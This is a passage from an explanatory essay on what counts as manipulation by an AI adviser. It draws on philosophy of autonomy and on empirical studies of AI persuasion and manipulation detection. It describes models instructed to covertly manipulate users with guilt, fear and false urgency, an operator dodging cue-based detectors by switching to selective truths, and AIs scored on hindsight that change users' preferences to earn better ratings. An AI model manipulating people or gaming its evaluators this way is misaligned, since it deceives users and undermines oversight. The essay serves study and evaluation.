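Cohen suspects that manipulation has no right definition, though these counterexamples may only mean that nobody has found it yet. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with typical features but no fixed combination that an influence must have. The features include exploiting the target's psychological weaknesses, being less than open, producing effects she does not want and departing from what people would expect in the situation. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most come in degrees, so some influences are clearly manipulative and others clearly are not, with no boundary between them.

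Small changes in context can move an influence along this range. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he tells her truthfully that she would meet useful people there, though he mainly hopes she will bring a friend he wants to date. Cohen thinks this is not manipulation, but that it would be if David approached Dina with the same advice and motive, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen also doubts that process alone can settle a case. Someone might present a valid proof to a listener who he knows will not follow it and will be too proud to admit that. Cohen thinks we need a practical sense of what manipulation is before we can apply any definition of it.

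Steven Byrnes, who works on making future AI systems safe, makes the more radical argument that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's choices begin with her and have no earlier causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action past Ahmed to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. But every choice has earlier causes, such as hunger, upbringing or something the person read that morning, so the chain of causes never stops at anyone's will. Byrnes adds that whether people call an influence counsel or manipulation depends partly on whether they like it.

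The mistaken picture does little harm among people, who cannot predict one another well. Byrnes expects it to fail for an AI that can. Such an AI would predict how both a plain fact and a guilt trip would affect what Mara wants. The better it predicted her, the less sense it would make to ask whether a message respected her free will. He worries that it could be sincerely averse to manipulating people and still steer them, believing it was giving good advice. Skilled human persuaders already do something similar when they call their methods inspiration or leadership.

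Byrnes is looking for an idea that could be built into an AI's own motives, which is harder than giving a judge a usable rule. His argument also does not apply to every criterion. Somebody who could predict Mara perfectly could still tell whether her belief depended on the evidence. It did if bad figures from other towns would have left her at 20%, but not if she would have ended at 83% whatever the figures were. That difference is real even if all her beliefs have earlier causes. Deception does not require free will either. It happens when one party says false or incomplete things and foreseeably leaves another with false beliefs that serve its purposes.

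The argument is a stronger objection to the test for framing. We can sensibly ask whether a surgeon would have used the same wording anyway, because she usually does not know how a particular patient will react. But an influencer that foresees the effect of every possible message cannot choose one without also choosing what Mara will believe.

### Rules for clear cases

A vague concept can still support a workable rule. Speed limits are useful even though driving does not become dangerous at any exact speed. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept of manipulation, but he thinks a legal right needs only an approximate one that picks out the forms a government should regulate. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we should find the specific feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of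 that sort is a problem. In version C, the judge would ask whether an adviser may invent a deadline, without having to settle whether doing so is manipulation.

Others reply that people can draw the line case by case, much as juries decide what was reasonable. Byrnes agrees that people have a general sense of which interactions are good and bad, but he worries that an influencer could gradually shift that sense until people approved of things they would once have rejected. Someone who has been successfully brainwashed will be delighted with the result. Byrnes therefore thinks that people should make the judgement beforehand. The protection could follow this advice if people decided in general terms, before any dispute, which methods of influence they would accept, and judges then applied those decisions.

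These replies are convincing for the invented deadline. They help much less with version B, where reasonable people could already disagree before the conversation began. A rule for clear cases, like a ban on listed practices, also leaves a capable influencer free to use tactics that fall just outside it.

### Applying the criteria to Mara

The table shows whether each of the three versions of Mara's case would count as a violation under each criterion, assuming she had asked for help making up her mind and not for one side of the argument.

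| Criterion | Version A: all the evidence | Version B: true but selected | Version C: guilt and false urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Partly: the guilt is open, the lie is not |
| Non-rational influence | No | No | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if the adviser thought the omitted evidence relevant | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes |
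| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Depends on motive | Yes | Yes |
| Negligent influence (Klenk) | Depends on motive | Yes | Yes |

Version C fails on every count except bypassing deliberation, because Mara did think about her neighbours and the Friday deadline. Concern for poorer neighbours might be a good reason to support a sale that would lower their bills, but neither that concern nor a deadline is evidence that the sale would lower them. If bills had risen in every town that sold its utility, the guilt and the urgency would have worked on her just as well. A judge can find all this in the log, but would have to call the buyer to learn that the deadline was false.

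The criteria give different results for version B. Every message gave Mara a true and relevant fact, so a judge who looks for pressure, emotion or faulty arguments will clear the adviser. A judge who asks what Mara was unaware of, or whether the messages would have changed if the evidence had, will find against the adviser, but needs to know what the adviser left out and why.

Version A passes every criterion that considers only what reached Mara. Gorin and Klenk would also ask why the adviser gave her all the evidence. Suppose its operator had tested several approaches and found that a full and fair account won the most support for the sale. The adviser would then have used honest argument only because it worked, and would have switched to guilt for a user on whom guilt worked better. On both Gorin's and Klenk's accounts, it manipulated her. Yet Mara received everything she needed to make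 up her mind, and it would be strange to tell her that her belief came from a violation. It would probably be sensible to leave her belief alone and investigate what the adviser had been telling everyone else.

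## Searching a conversation for manipulative techniques

People test AI systems for manipulation without an agreed philosophical definition of it. They list techniques that most people would call manipulative, such as guilt trips and invented deadlines, and look for these "manipulative cues" in what the system wrote. An evaluator defines each cue in writing, labels every message that contains one, checks the labels against human judgement and compares how often the cues appear under different conditions. A judge could search the log of Mara's conversations in the same way.

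In the Google DeepMind study mentioned earlier, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in conversations and measured whether people changed their minds. Their results give some idea of how much a judge can infer about a change of belief from the number of cues.

### The eight cues

The researchers started from an earlier taxonomy of harmful persuasion. They consulted experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and kept the eight cues the experts thought most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate. The examples below are invented messages to Mara.

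| Cue | What the influencer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the target feel that she is acting badly, or doing harm by not acting | "Your poorer neighbours are paying for your hesitation." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or makes one up | "Without a sale, your water won't be safe by next year." |
| Othering and maligning | Gives an out-group bad qualities or blames it unfairly | "The people fighting this only care about their own jobs." |
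| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in the people and institutions that inform the target | "The local paper will never tell you the truth about this." |
| Doubt in the target's perception | Makes her question her memory, abilities or point of view | "You agreed with me last week. Have you forgotten?" |
| False promise | Offers a reward that is very unlikely and that the influencer cannot ensure | "Your bill will halve by spring." |
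| Social conformity pressure | Presses her to follow the norms of a group | "Everyone on your street supports the sale." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pushes her to decide quickly by stressing a time limit or a shortage | "The buyer walks away on Friday." |

Several of these definitions depend on facts outside the conversation. A warning about unsafe water is an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates the danger, so whoever labels it has to know how dangerous the water is. The written definition of false urgency includes pressure and a limited timeframe, but not whether the deadline is real. Someone who reads only the log could therefore label real and invented deadlines the same way.

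The list also doesn't include flattery, false statistics, or the omission of contrary evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders used flattery more often than human ones did.

### The experiments

Each of the nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, on one subject in one country. The public policy experiments had 3,603 participants, the finance experiments 3,309 and the health experiments 3,189. Participants in the policy experiments considered a proposal from their own country, such as a single national minimum wage in India or an end to tax breaks for private schools in Britain. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 for the Americans, between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

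All participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which argued for one side. The model had a covert goal in every conversation. In what the researchers call explicit steering, they told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative cues. In non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal but no cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

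After a second rating, participants could act on their view. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give some or all of their bonus to a campaign group, both of which the researchers had invented. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the model's side. They counted it as strengthened if the person started neutral or on that side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Mara's move from 30 to 83 would count as a flip.

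### Whether the labels are right

Another AI model, the labeller, searched the replies for cues. To check its labels, the researchers collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers on 499 replies from 271 conversations, and more from outside experts and their own team.

The labeller was 94.8% accurate on clear examples, which two to five experts had annotated. Of the replies it flagged, 92.8% contained the cue (precision), and it found 93.8% of all replies containing the cue (recall).

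The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the labeller had flagged, up to 100 for each cue. This set had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. The labeller's accuracy against two human raters fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9%.

The human raters may not have been right either. On a small sample of the hard cases, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Experts' agreement was 0.15 with the labeller and −0.046 with lay raters. The researchers take this to suggest that the labeller had learned a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues. But 0.15 is barely better than chance, so people may have no shared answer in the borderline cases for a labeller to learn.

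A judge can probably rely on such a labeller to find blatant cues. When it flags something less obvious, the judge should read the message and decide. The researchers had validated the labeller only on political conversations, so they counted cues only in the policy experiments.

### More cues without more effect

The labeller found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers had told the model to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues.

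The results for participants look quite different. The table gives the share of eligible participants in the policy experiments who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
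| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Talking to the model changed more minds and won more signatures than reading the cards. None of the differences between the two kinds of steering was statistically significant, although one model used cues more than three times as often as the other. The extra cues may still have had an effect, because with roughly 500 people behind each flip rate, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

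In the other subjects, the instruction to manipulate sometimes had an effect. In finance it raised the share of strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49%. In health it raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%, while the cards alone flipped 46%. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues were responsible. Participants in the health experiments also rated the model as more knowledgeable and helpful when it had been told to manipulate, which might explain the result just as well.

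Participants gave little sign of noticing the manipulation. Those who discussed policy rated the model's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it was instructed to manipulate them and 4.25 when it was not. They found it slightly less balanced with the instruction (3.50) than without it (3.70).

The researchers also compared conversations that contained a given cue with conversations that didn't. People were less likely to move towards the model's side or act on it when the model had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions they get information from. These associations should be treated with some caution because the researchers did not correct for the number they tested and had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

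Appeals to guilt may make people resist, but the model may also have used them because people were already resisting. Only an experiment that inserted such appeals into some conversations at random could show which came first.

A judge can find a violation only if the adviser used a forbidden method and the belief changed because of it. A count of cues is evidence about the method. If Mara's log contains a dozen appeals to guilt, that is good evidence that the adviser tried to manipulate her, but not yet evidence that guilt moved her from 30% to 83%. In the DeepMind experiments, appeals to guilt were associated with less belief change. A low count doesn't clear the adviser either, since the model that used far fewer cues changed about as many minds.

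In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested different detectors and got a similar result. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask an AI model for everyday advice, on subjects such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, either benign or harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved.

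Shen and colleagues had more success asking language models to predict the shift directly. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the shift, and others consistently underestimated it. The predictions are too inaccurate for a judge to work out how far a particular conversation should have moved Mara.

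### Facts as the main lever

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations of the change other than cues. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, including telling stories, reframing the issue in moral terms, presenting facts and evidence, and a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

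The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group, against 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique campaigners use in long doorstep conversations, both did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual, a common worry, added less than half a point on average.

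The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. They had randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so other features of the fact-heavy conversations could account for part of this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides more direct evidence, since limiting how much the AI could say cut its persuasiveness to the level of skilled humans. The human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive.

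This is partly reassuring, because rational persuasion is supposed to involve giving people evidence, but a checkable claim may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. In a test beforehand, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the more persuasive setups tended to produce less accurate claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models they tested, was accurate in 78% of its claims under other instructions but only 62% when told to concentrate on information.

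The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which nearly 30% (six or seven) would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had fewer than six claims, about one of them inaccurate.

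Inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, but they still misinformed people.

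None of the eight cues covers an adviser that invents figures for other towns, so a judge who searches the log for cues should also check the facts in it.

### Conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs

Conversations made up mostly of evidence can produce large, lasting changes of belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and say what convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

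The change was large for a belief that people tend to hold stubbornly, but Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

*Science* published an expression of concern about the paper after the team found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, and the reduction in conspiracy beliefs is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the result in two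 independent experiments.

Later experiments tested why and how widely the conversations work. *Just the facts* varied features of the conversation across eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on trust in machines. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the result to beliefs rooted in a long history of prejudice.

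Researchers have also tried the method on theories too new for anyone to have assembled a rebuttal. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment that, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, recruited 789 Americans who held conspiratorial views about it. A second experiment followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot could counter the theories in both cases, and that it was instructed to admit when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion.

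A shift as large as Mara's could therefore come from three rounds of accurate rebuttal, which most people would call fair persuasion.

The same kind of conversation can also create a false belief. In the conspiracy experiment described earlier (revised as *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026), researchers let models lie and told them to argue for or against a theory. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the model that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that corrected them, and came away trusting AI more. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories. Checking the claims would therefore have protected these people better than relying on their sense of having been informed.

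### Error rates of other detectors

Detectors vary widely in how well they work, and the error rate from one test may not carry over to another. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) gives scores for individual techniques on the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Name-calling scored 0.56 in Bulgarian but only 0.09 in Russian. Guilt by association, which discredits an idea by linking it to people the audience dislikes, scored zero in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian, though the test had only 22 to 32 examples in each language. False dilemmas scored hardly better. Someone using such a detector would mostly find the crude techniques.

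A detector can agree closely with people on one source of text and still fail on another. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), researchers trained a model to recognise propaganda, and its labels for articles by the language model Llama 3.1 matched those of three human annotators almost perfectly. Among articles that were not propaganda, it flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral 3's. If a judge uses a detector on one AI adviser that was validated on another, the number of manipulative techniques it finds may partly reflect the new adviser's writing style.

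Detecting manipulation while it happens is harder still. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested when several language models would intervene in 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones, shown to them turn by turn. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in 120 of the scams and one of the legitimate conversations. A warning from it would be strong evidence of a scam, but the lack of one would mean little because it missed half the scams. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 58 of the scams (24%) and 19 of the legitimate conversations (32%), so a warning from it made a scam slightly less likely. Qwen 2.5 7B never intervened. These are small, fairly old models and newer ones may do better, but a judge should ask how often a model misses scams and how often it raises false alarms before giving its warnings any weight.

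Human and AI labellers have particular trouble with statements that mislead without being false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, both kinds of labeller agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category. The persuaders in that study misled people without also saying something false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, though the low agreement suggests that labellers may have missed some cases.

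Many evaluators simulate users to avoid the cost of recruiting people. In *CogManip* (2026), for example, one AI model played the human user in conversations with 13 other models, and another version of that model scored the conversations for manipulation. A simulated user cannot show whether a real person would have changed her mind, and using one may also distort the count of manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants and found cues in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, both more than double the figures for real people.

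### What a count would find in Mara's log

Those simulations also included a model that had no covert goal and was told only to help the participant reach a decision. The labeller still flagged 1.9% of its replies. This is a rough guide to how often a judge should expect cues from an honest adviser, although the rate may be lower with real people.

Suppose that Mara's adviser sent her ten replies a day for 21 days, or 210 in all. An honest adviser would get about four flags. An adviser with only a covert goal would get about 18 at the rate the researchers found in real conversations, and one under explicit steering would get about 64. The judge can compare Mara's log with these figures, but should use a rate measured on similar conversations if there is one.

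Version A would produce about four flags, perhaps a few more. The adviser might truthfully tell Mara that higher bills would hurt her poorer neighbours, or that the council votes on Friday, and a labeller could mark the first as an appeal to guilt and the second as false urgency. A judge who treated any flag as a violation would condemn a fair adviser.

Version B would produce about the same number. The adviser never frightens Mara, rushes her or insults anyone, and its messages are all true, so a fact check would find nothing wrong. Neither search would show a difference between the advisers in versions A and B.

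**Version C** is the one a count can catch, since guilt and false urgency are both on the list. If the adviser used them in one reply out of ten, the labeller would flag about 20 replies, far more than an honest adviser should produce. But if it made Mara feel guilty once and invented the Friday deadline once, the total would hardly change. A count gives every flagged message the same weight, though one well-timed lie can sway someone more than many mild appeals. The judge should read each flagged message and check its claims, and use the total mainly to compare advisers.

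An operator that knew judges would search its messages for these cues could switch from version C's approach to version B's. Based on these experiments, it would probably persuade Mara just as well.

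## The outcome test: whose endorsement counts

People often judge an influence by asking whether the person would endorse its result on reflection. This seems simpler than choosing between rival accounts of manipulation, and it leaves the decision with Mara. But Mara changed during the conversations, so the judge could go by what she thought before them, what she thinks now, or what she would think with far more time and information. These three tests often give different answers.

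Let M₀ be Mara before the first conversation, M₁ Mara after the last one, and M* Mara after idealised reflection. Let E(X, c) mean that X, knowing everything the adviser did, would endorse c.

- On the hindsight test, c is acceptable if E(M₁, c).
- On the foresight test, c is acceptable if E(M₀, c).
- On the idealised test, c is acceptable if E(M*, c).

Here c can be either the belief Mara ended up with or the method the adviser used to get her there. She might accept one and reject the other. For example, she might be glad to have learned that her bills will fall but furious that the adviser invented a deadline.

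### The later self, looking back

M₁ is the only one of the three whom the judge can interview. Her answer is useful if the adviser changed her opinion of the sale but left her standards alone. In version C, the judge could show her that nobody ever set a Friday deadline. If she is angry about it, that is good evidence of a violation.

The test fails in the most important case, which Byrnes warned about, where brainwashing leaves the victim delighted. Suppose the adviser had also convinced Mara that indecisive people need a firm push. She would then thank the adviser for the deadline even after learning it was false. An influencer that changes someone more thoroughly is therefore more likely to pass the test.

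Philosophers found a version of this problem in Harry Frankfurt's theory that a desire is a person's own when she endorses it with a higher-order desire, which is a desire about her desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to act on that craving. On Frankfurt's account, he acts freely if he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

One objection is that if a desire is the smoker's own only because he endorses it, he presumably needs a third-order desire to endorse the second, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts theories by how they respond to this regress. Some, including Frankfurt's, rely on how a person's desires are structured now, while others also require her to have gone through the right procedure.

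Manipulation is a more serious problem for the structural theories. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman points out that someone could condition a person so thoroughly that all her desires come from the conditioning and fit together. Looking at her whole life doesn't solve the problem, because a manipulator could shape that too.

A victim of conditioning might not see through it even if somebody told her about it. The philosopher Robert Young proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she still identifies with it once she knows how she came to have it. Christman replies that strong enough conditioning would also control whether she identifies with the desire. This is why the hindsight test fails even though E(M₁, c) assumes that Mara knows everything the adviser did.

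An objection from M₁ should count for more than her approval, because both fair persuasion and successful manipulation would produce approval. Her objection isn't conclusive, since a campaigner against the sale may have influenced her afterwards, or she may be embarrassed at having changed her mind.

### How the belief arose

Christman's own solution was to look at the history of the desire. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the conditions, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

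- she did not resist its development while paying attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why she did not resist;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

This handles brainwashing better. The victim approves now, but she would have fought the process if she had understood it, or would have failed to fight it only because it had disabled her judgement. Mara would probably have resisted the false deadline in version C if she had known it was false. In version B, she would have had to notice how the adviser was choosing its examples. Many people who had asked for help making up their minds would object to that.

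The judge still has to decide which influences inhibit self-reflection. Hypnosis and exhaustion are easy cases, but guilt can either stop people from thinking clearly or make them think harder about what they owe others. So the second condition raises the same questions as the process test.

Christman does not forbid unusual methods, because for any process that seems to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his cravings would be an ordinary example. Christman later restated the test in terms of whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude, and Quante (2012) assesses that version in *Autonomous by default*.

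Alfred Mele thinks the original conditions are incomplete because they require that the person's past reflection was rational, but not that she can reflect rationally now. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality too. According to *Beyond History*, Mele also argues that full autonomy covers keeping an attitude and acting on it, as well as acquiring it.

Suppose Mara reached 83% through a fair hearing, and the adviser then spent a year steering her away from any evidence against the sale. Her belief would not change, so a protection that covers only changes of belief would not apply, even though she had lost the chance to change her mind.

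Looking at history can also demand too much. The usual view requires an autonomous desire to have proper origins. On Mikhail Valdman's theory, origins are irrelevant, and the person must have decided, after deliberating, that the desire is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* argues that many autonomous desires meet neither standard. Most people, for instance, never chose to love their home town and have never deliberated about whether to go on loving it. Valdman's theory also seems to return the decision to the later self, who might deliberate carefully with standards that a manipulator gave her. The judge should therefore look for something wrong in the history of Mara's belief, without requiring her to prove that its history was good.

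Christman wrote mainly about preferences and left open whether his account applies to beliefs. We can check Mara's estimate of future bills against evidence, unlike her love of her home town, and we can use this difference when applying the foresight test.

### The earlier self, judging in advance

M₀ is a valuable witness because the adviser had not yet influenced her. But if the judge asks whether she endorses believing that a sale would probably lower bills, she will say no. She gives it a 30% chance, so she thinks 83% is a mistake. A judge who relied only on her answer would forbid all persuasion, including the fair hearing in version A.

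It is better to ask M₀ how she thinks she should respond to various kinds of evidence. Her answer gives a conditional probability, P₀(H | K), where H is the claim that a sale would lower bills and K is everything the adviser told her and how it chose what to tell her. The change passes the test if her final belief in H is close to P₀(H | K).

In version B this makes a large difference. Suppose ten similar towns have sold their utilities. Mara thinks each town had a 70% chance of its bills falling if sales generally work, and a 30% chance if they don't. The adviser tells her about three towns where bills fell. If it had picked them at random, they would multiply her odds by (7/3)³, or about 12.7. She would go from 30% to 84%, almost exactly where she ended up.

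But the adviser was looking for towns where bills fell. It would find at least three such towns 99.8% of the time if sales work, and about 62% of the time if they don't. Hearing about them should multiply her odds by only 1.6, which raises her belief to 41%. M₀ would endorse that change, but not the other 42 points. In version C she got no evidence about future bills, so she should have stayed at about 30%.

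One problem is that M₀ may have bad views about evidence. If she believed that private companies forge all their figures, she would reject even an honest report, and the judge would have to call the honest adviser a manipulator. A person can also learn better standards of evidence, for example in a statistics course, but her earlier self would have assessed the lessons by her old, worse standards.

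Values are harder still, because there may be nothing like P₀(H | K) to consult. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which can change a person's preferences, plans and way of living. Paul's most famous example is an offer to become a vampire. Vampires may all tell you it is wonderful, but you can't know what it would be like for you until you are one.

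Having a child raises the same problem in everyday life. Someone who never wanted children may have one, be glad, and hold values her earlier self would not have recognised. Farbod Akhlaghi, a philosopher quoted in the New Statesman, asks whether the preferences of the present self or the future self should matter. A judge who always asks M₀ favours the present self without giving a reason.

*Who are you?* explains Paul's argument that such a choice can't be both rational and authentic, because an authentic choice would have to rest on knowledge that only the experience provides. Her solution is to choose based on "revelation", that is, on whether you want to find out what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this ignores a person's existing identity and moral reasons. Someone deciding whether to leave a sick parent and join a distant monastery should think about more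 than what the monastery would be like.

Revelation gives M₀ a way to accept changes she can't foresee, since she could agree to an experience without agreeing in advance to whatever she comes to value afterwards. But it doesn't help the judge much, because brainwashing would also reveal what it is like to be the person she becomes. M₀ would still need some other reason to accept the monastery and refuse the brainwashing.

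Suppose the adviser suggests Mara spend a week with a family who can't pay their water bill. She comes back caring much less about who owns the pipes and much more about who gets cut off. M₀ might have said beforehand that nothing could make her care less about public ownership. Most people would still say Mara had learned something, unless the adviser had predicted this effect and chosen the family for that reason.

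### Foresight and hindsight in AI alignment

Researchers who want AI systems to do what people want must also choose whose endorsement counts. The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. People approve plans whose predicted camera footage looks good, so they could approve a plan that tampers with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. Most of the report is about how to get the AI to reveal what it knows in such cases. An appendix covers plans that tamper with people's judgement.

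Suppose that an AI picks the action whose result will get the best rating. Let w(a) be the world that action a leads to, U₀ the rating that Mara would give now, and Uₐ the rating that she would give after the action had changed her. The two ways of scoring an action are then:

- hindsight score = Uₐ(w(a))
- foresight score = U₀(w(a))

Under hindsight scoring, the AI can raise the score by improving the world or by making Mara easier to please, and the second may take much less effort. Suppose Mara now rates a public utility with fair bills 8 out of 10 and a private one with higher bills 3. If the AI can bring about the utility's sale and also get her to rate the result 9, it will do so under hindsight scoring. Foresight scoring uses her current rating of 3 for the private utility, so the AI would not pursue the sale.

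An operator could create the wrong incentive without intending to. If it trains its adviser on how satisfied users are after three weeks, it rewards every method that produces satisfied users, including methods that change what satisfies them.

Mara's opinions can still change under foresight scoring. She can learn from the AI's predictions about bills, leaks and cut-offs before she rates the sale. But if the predicted future is very different from the present, she may not understand it well enough to rate it. Asking whether the people in that future are happy with it would be hindsight evaluation again, because manipulated people would be happy too.

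Christiano and colleagues give an example in which someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, the viewer has decided that paperclips are wonderful and spends his time making them. Neither he nor anyone who reviews his reasoning can find where it went wrong. If his final opinion were the test, the advertisement would count as a great success.

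Their idea is to consider all the advertisements he might have watched instead. Beforehand he had no strong preference between them. In nearly all the worlds where he watched a different one, he ends up thinking that a life spent making paperclips is a bad idea. His actual conclusion is the exception, so he should distrust it, even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked. This reasoning only makes sense if successful manipulation is rare, which is plausible when it takes careful design to produce.

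A rare conclusion might be the right one. The researchers imagine that people need a particular kind of air to think clearly and would slowly go mad in most others. Averaging over every possible atmosphere would favour the opinions of the mad, so the researchers suggest a presumption in favour of conditions like those people are adapted to. For Mara, the equivalent might be an excellent report on water prices that she would have missed in most versions of her life. If M₀ could recognise the report as a better source than an advertisement, the judge would not treat the two as interchangeable. If she couldn't, averaging would count against the conclusion Mara drew from the report.

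The researchers also suggest separating the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it, so that making those people easy to please doesn't improve the world's score. For questions about the distant future, they propose a chain of trust. Mara judges which possible version of herself tomorrow she would defer to, that version does the same for the following day, and so on, so each version needs to understand only a small change.

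Small changes can add up to one that the first Mara, M₀, would have rejected. Earlier, Mara went from 30% to 83% in 21 daily steps of at most three points each. Each day's Mara might accept the next step, so E(Mₜ, the change from Mₜ to Mₜ₊₁) can hold on every day t even though E(M₀, the change from M₀ to M₂₁) does not. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it whenever they trust tomorrow's self to make tomorrow's decisions. But in ordinary life nobody is choosing each day's change with the last day in mind. If somebody is choosing the changes that way, the judge should also ask M₀ about the total change.

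The researchers present all this as a best guess that needs much more work. They also don't expect the methods in their report to make an AI disclose subtle manipulation, so a judge couldn't rely on the adviser to say whether it had manipulated Mara.

### The idealised self

Idealised reflection is supposed to correct the faults of both real Maras, because M* knows more than M₀ and has had time to recover from whatever the adviser did to M₁. But M* is hypothetical, so somebody has to decide what she would think.

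Sometimes it is easy to tell what a better-informed person would want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known, so in an obvious sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea to humanity. He proposed building a superintelligent system that would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act only where the wishes of these idealized people agreed.

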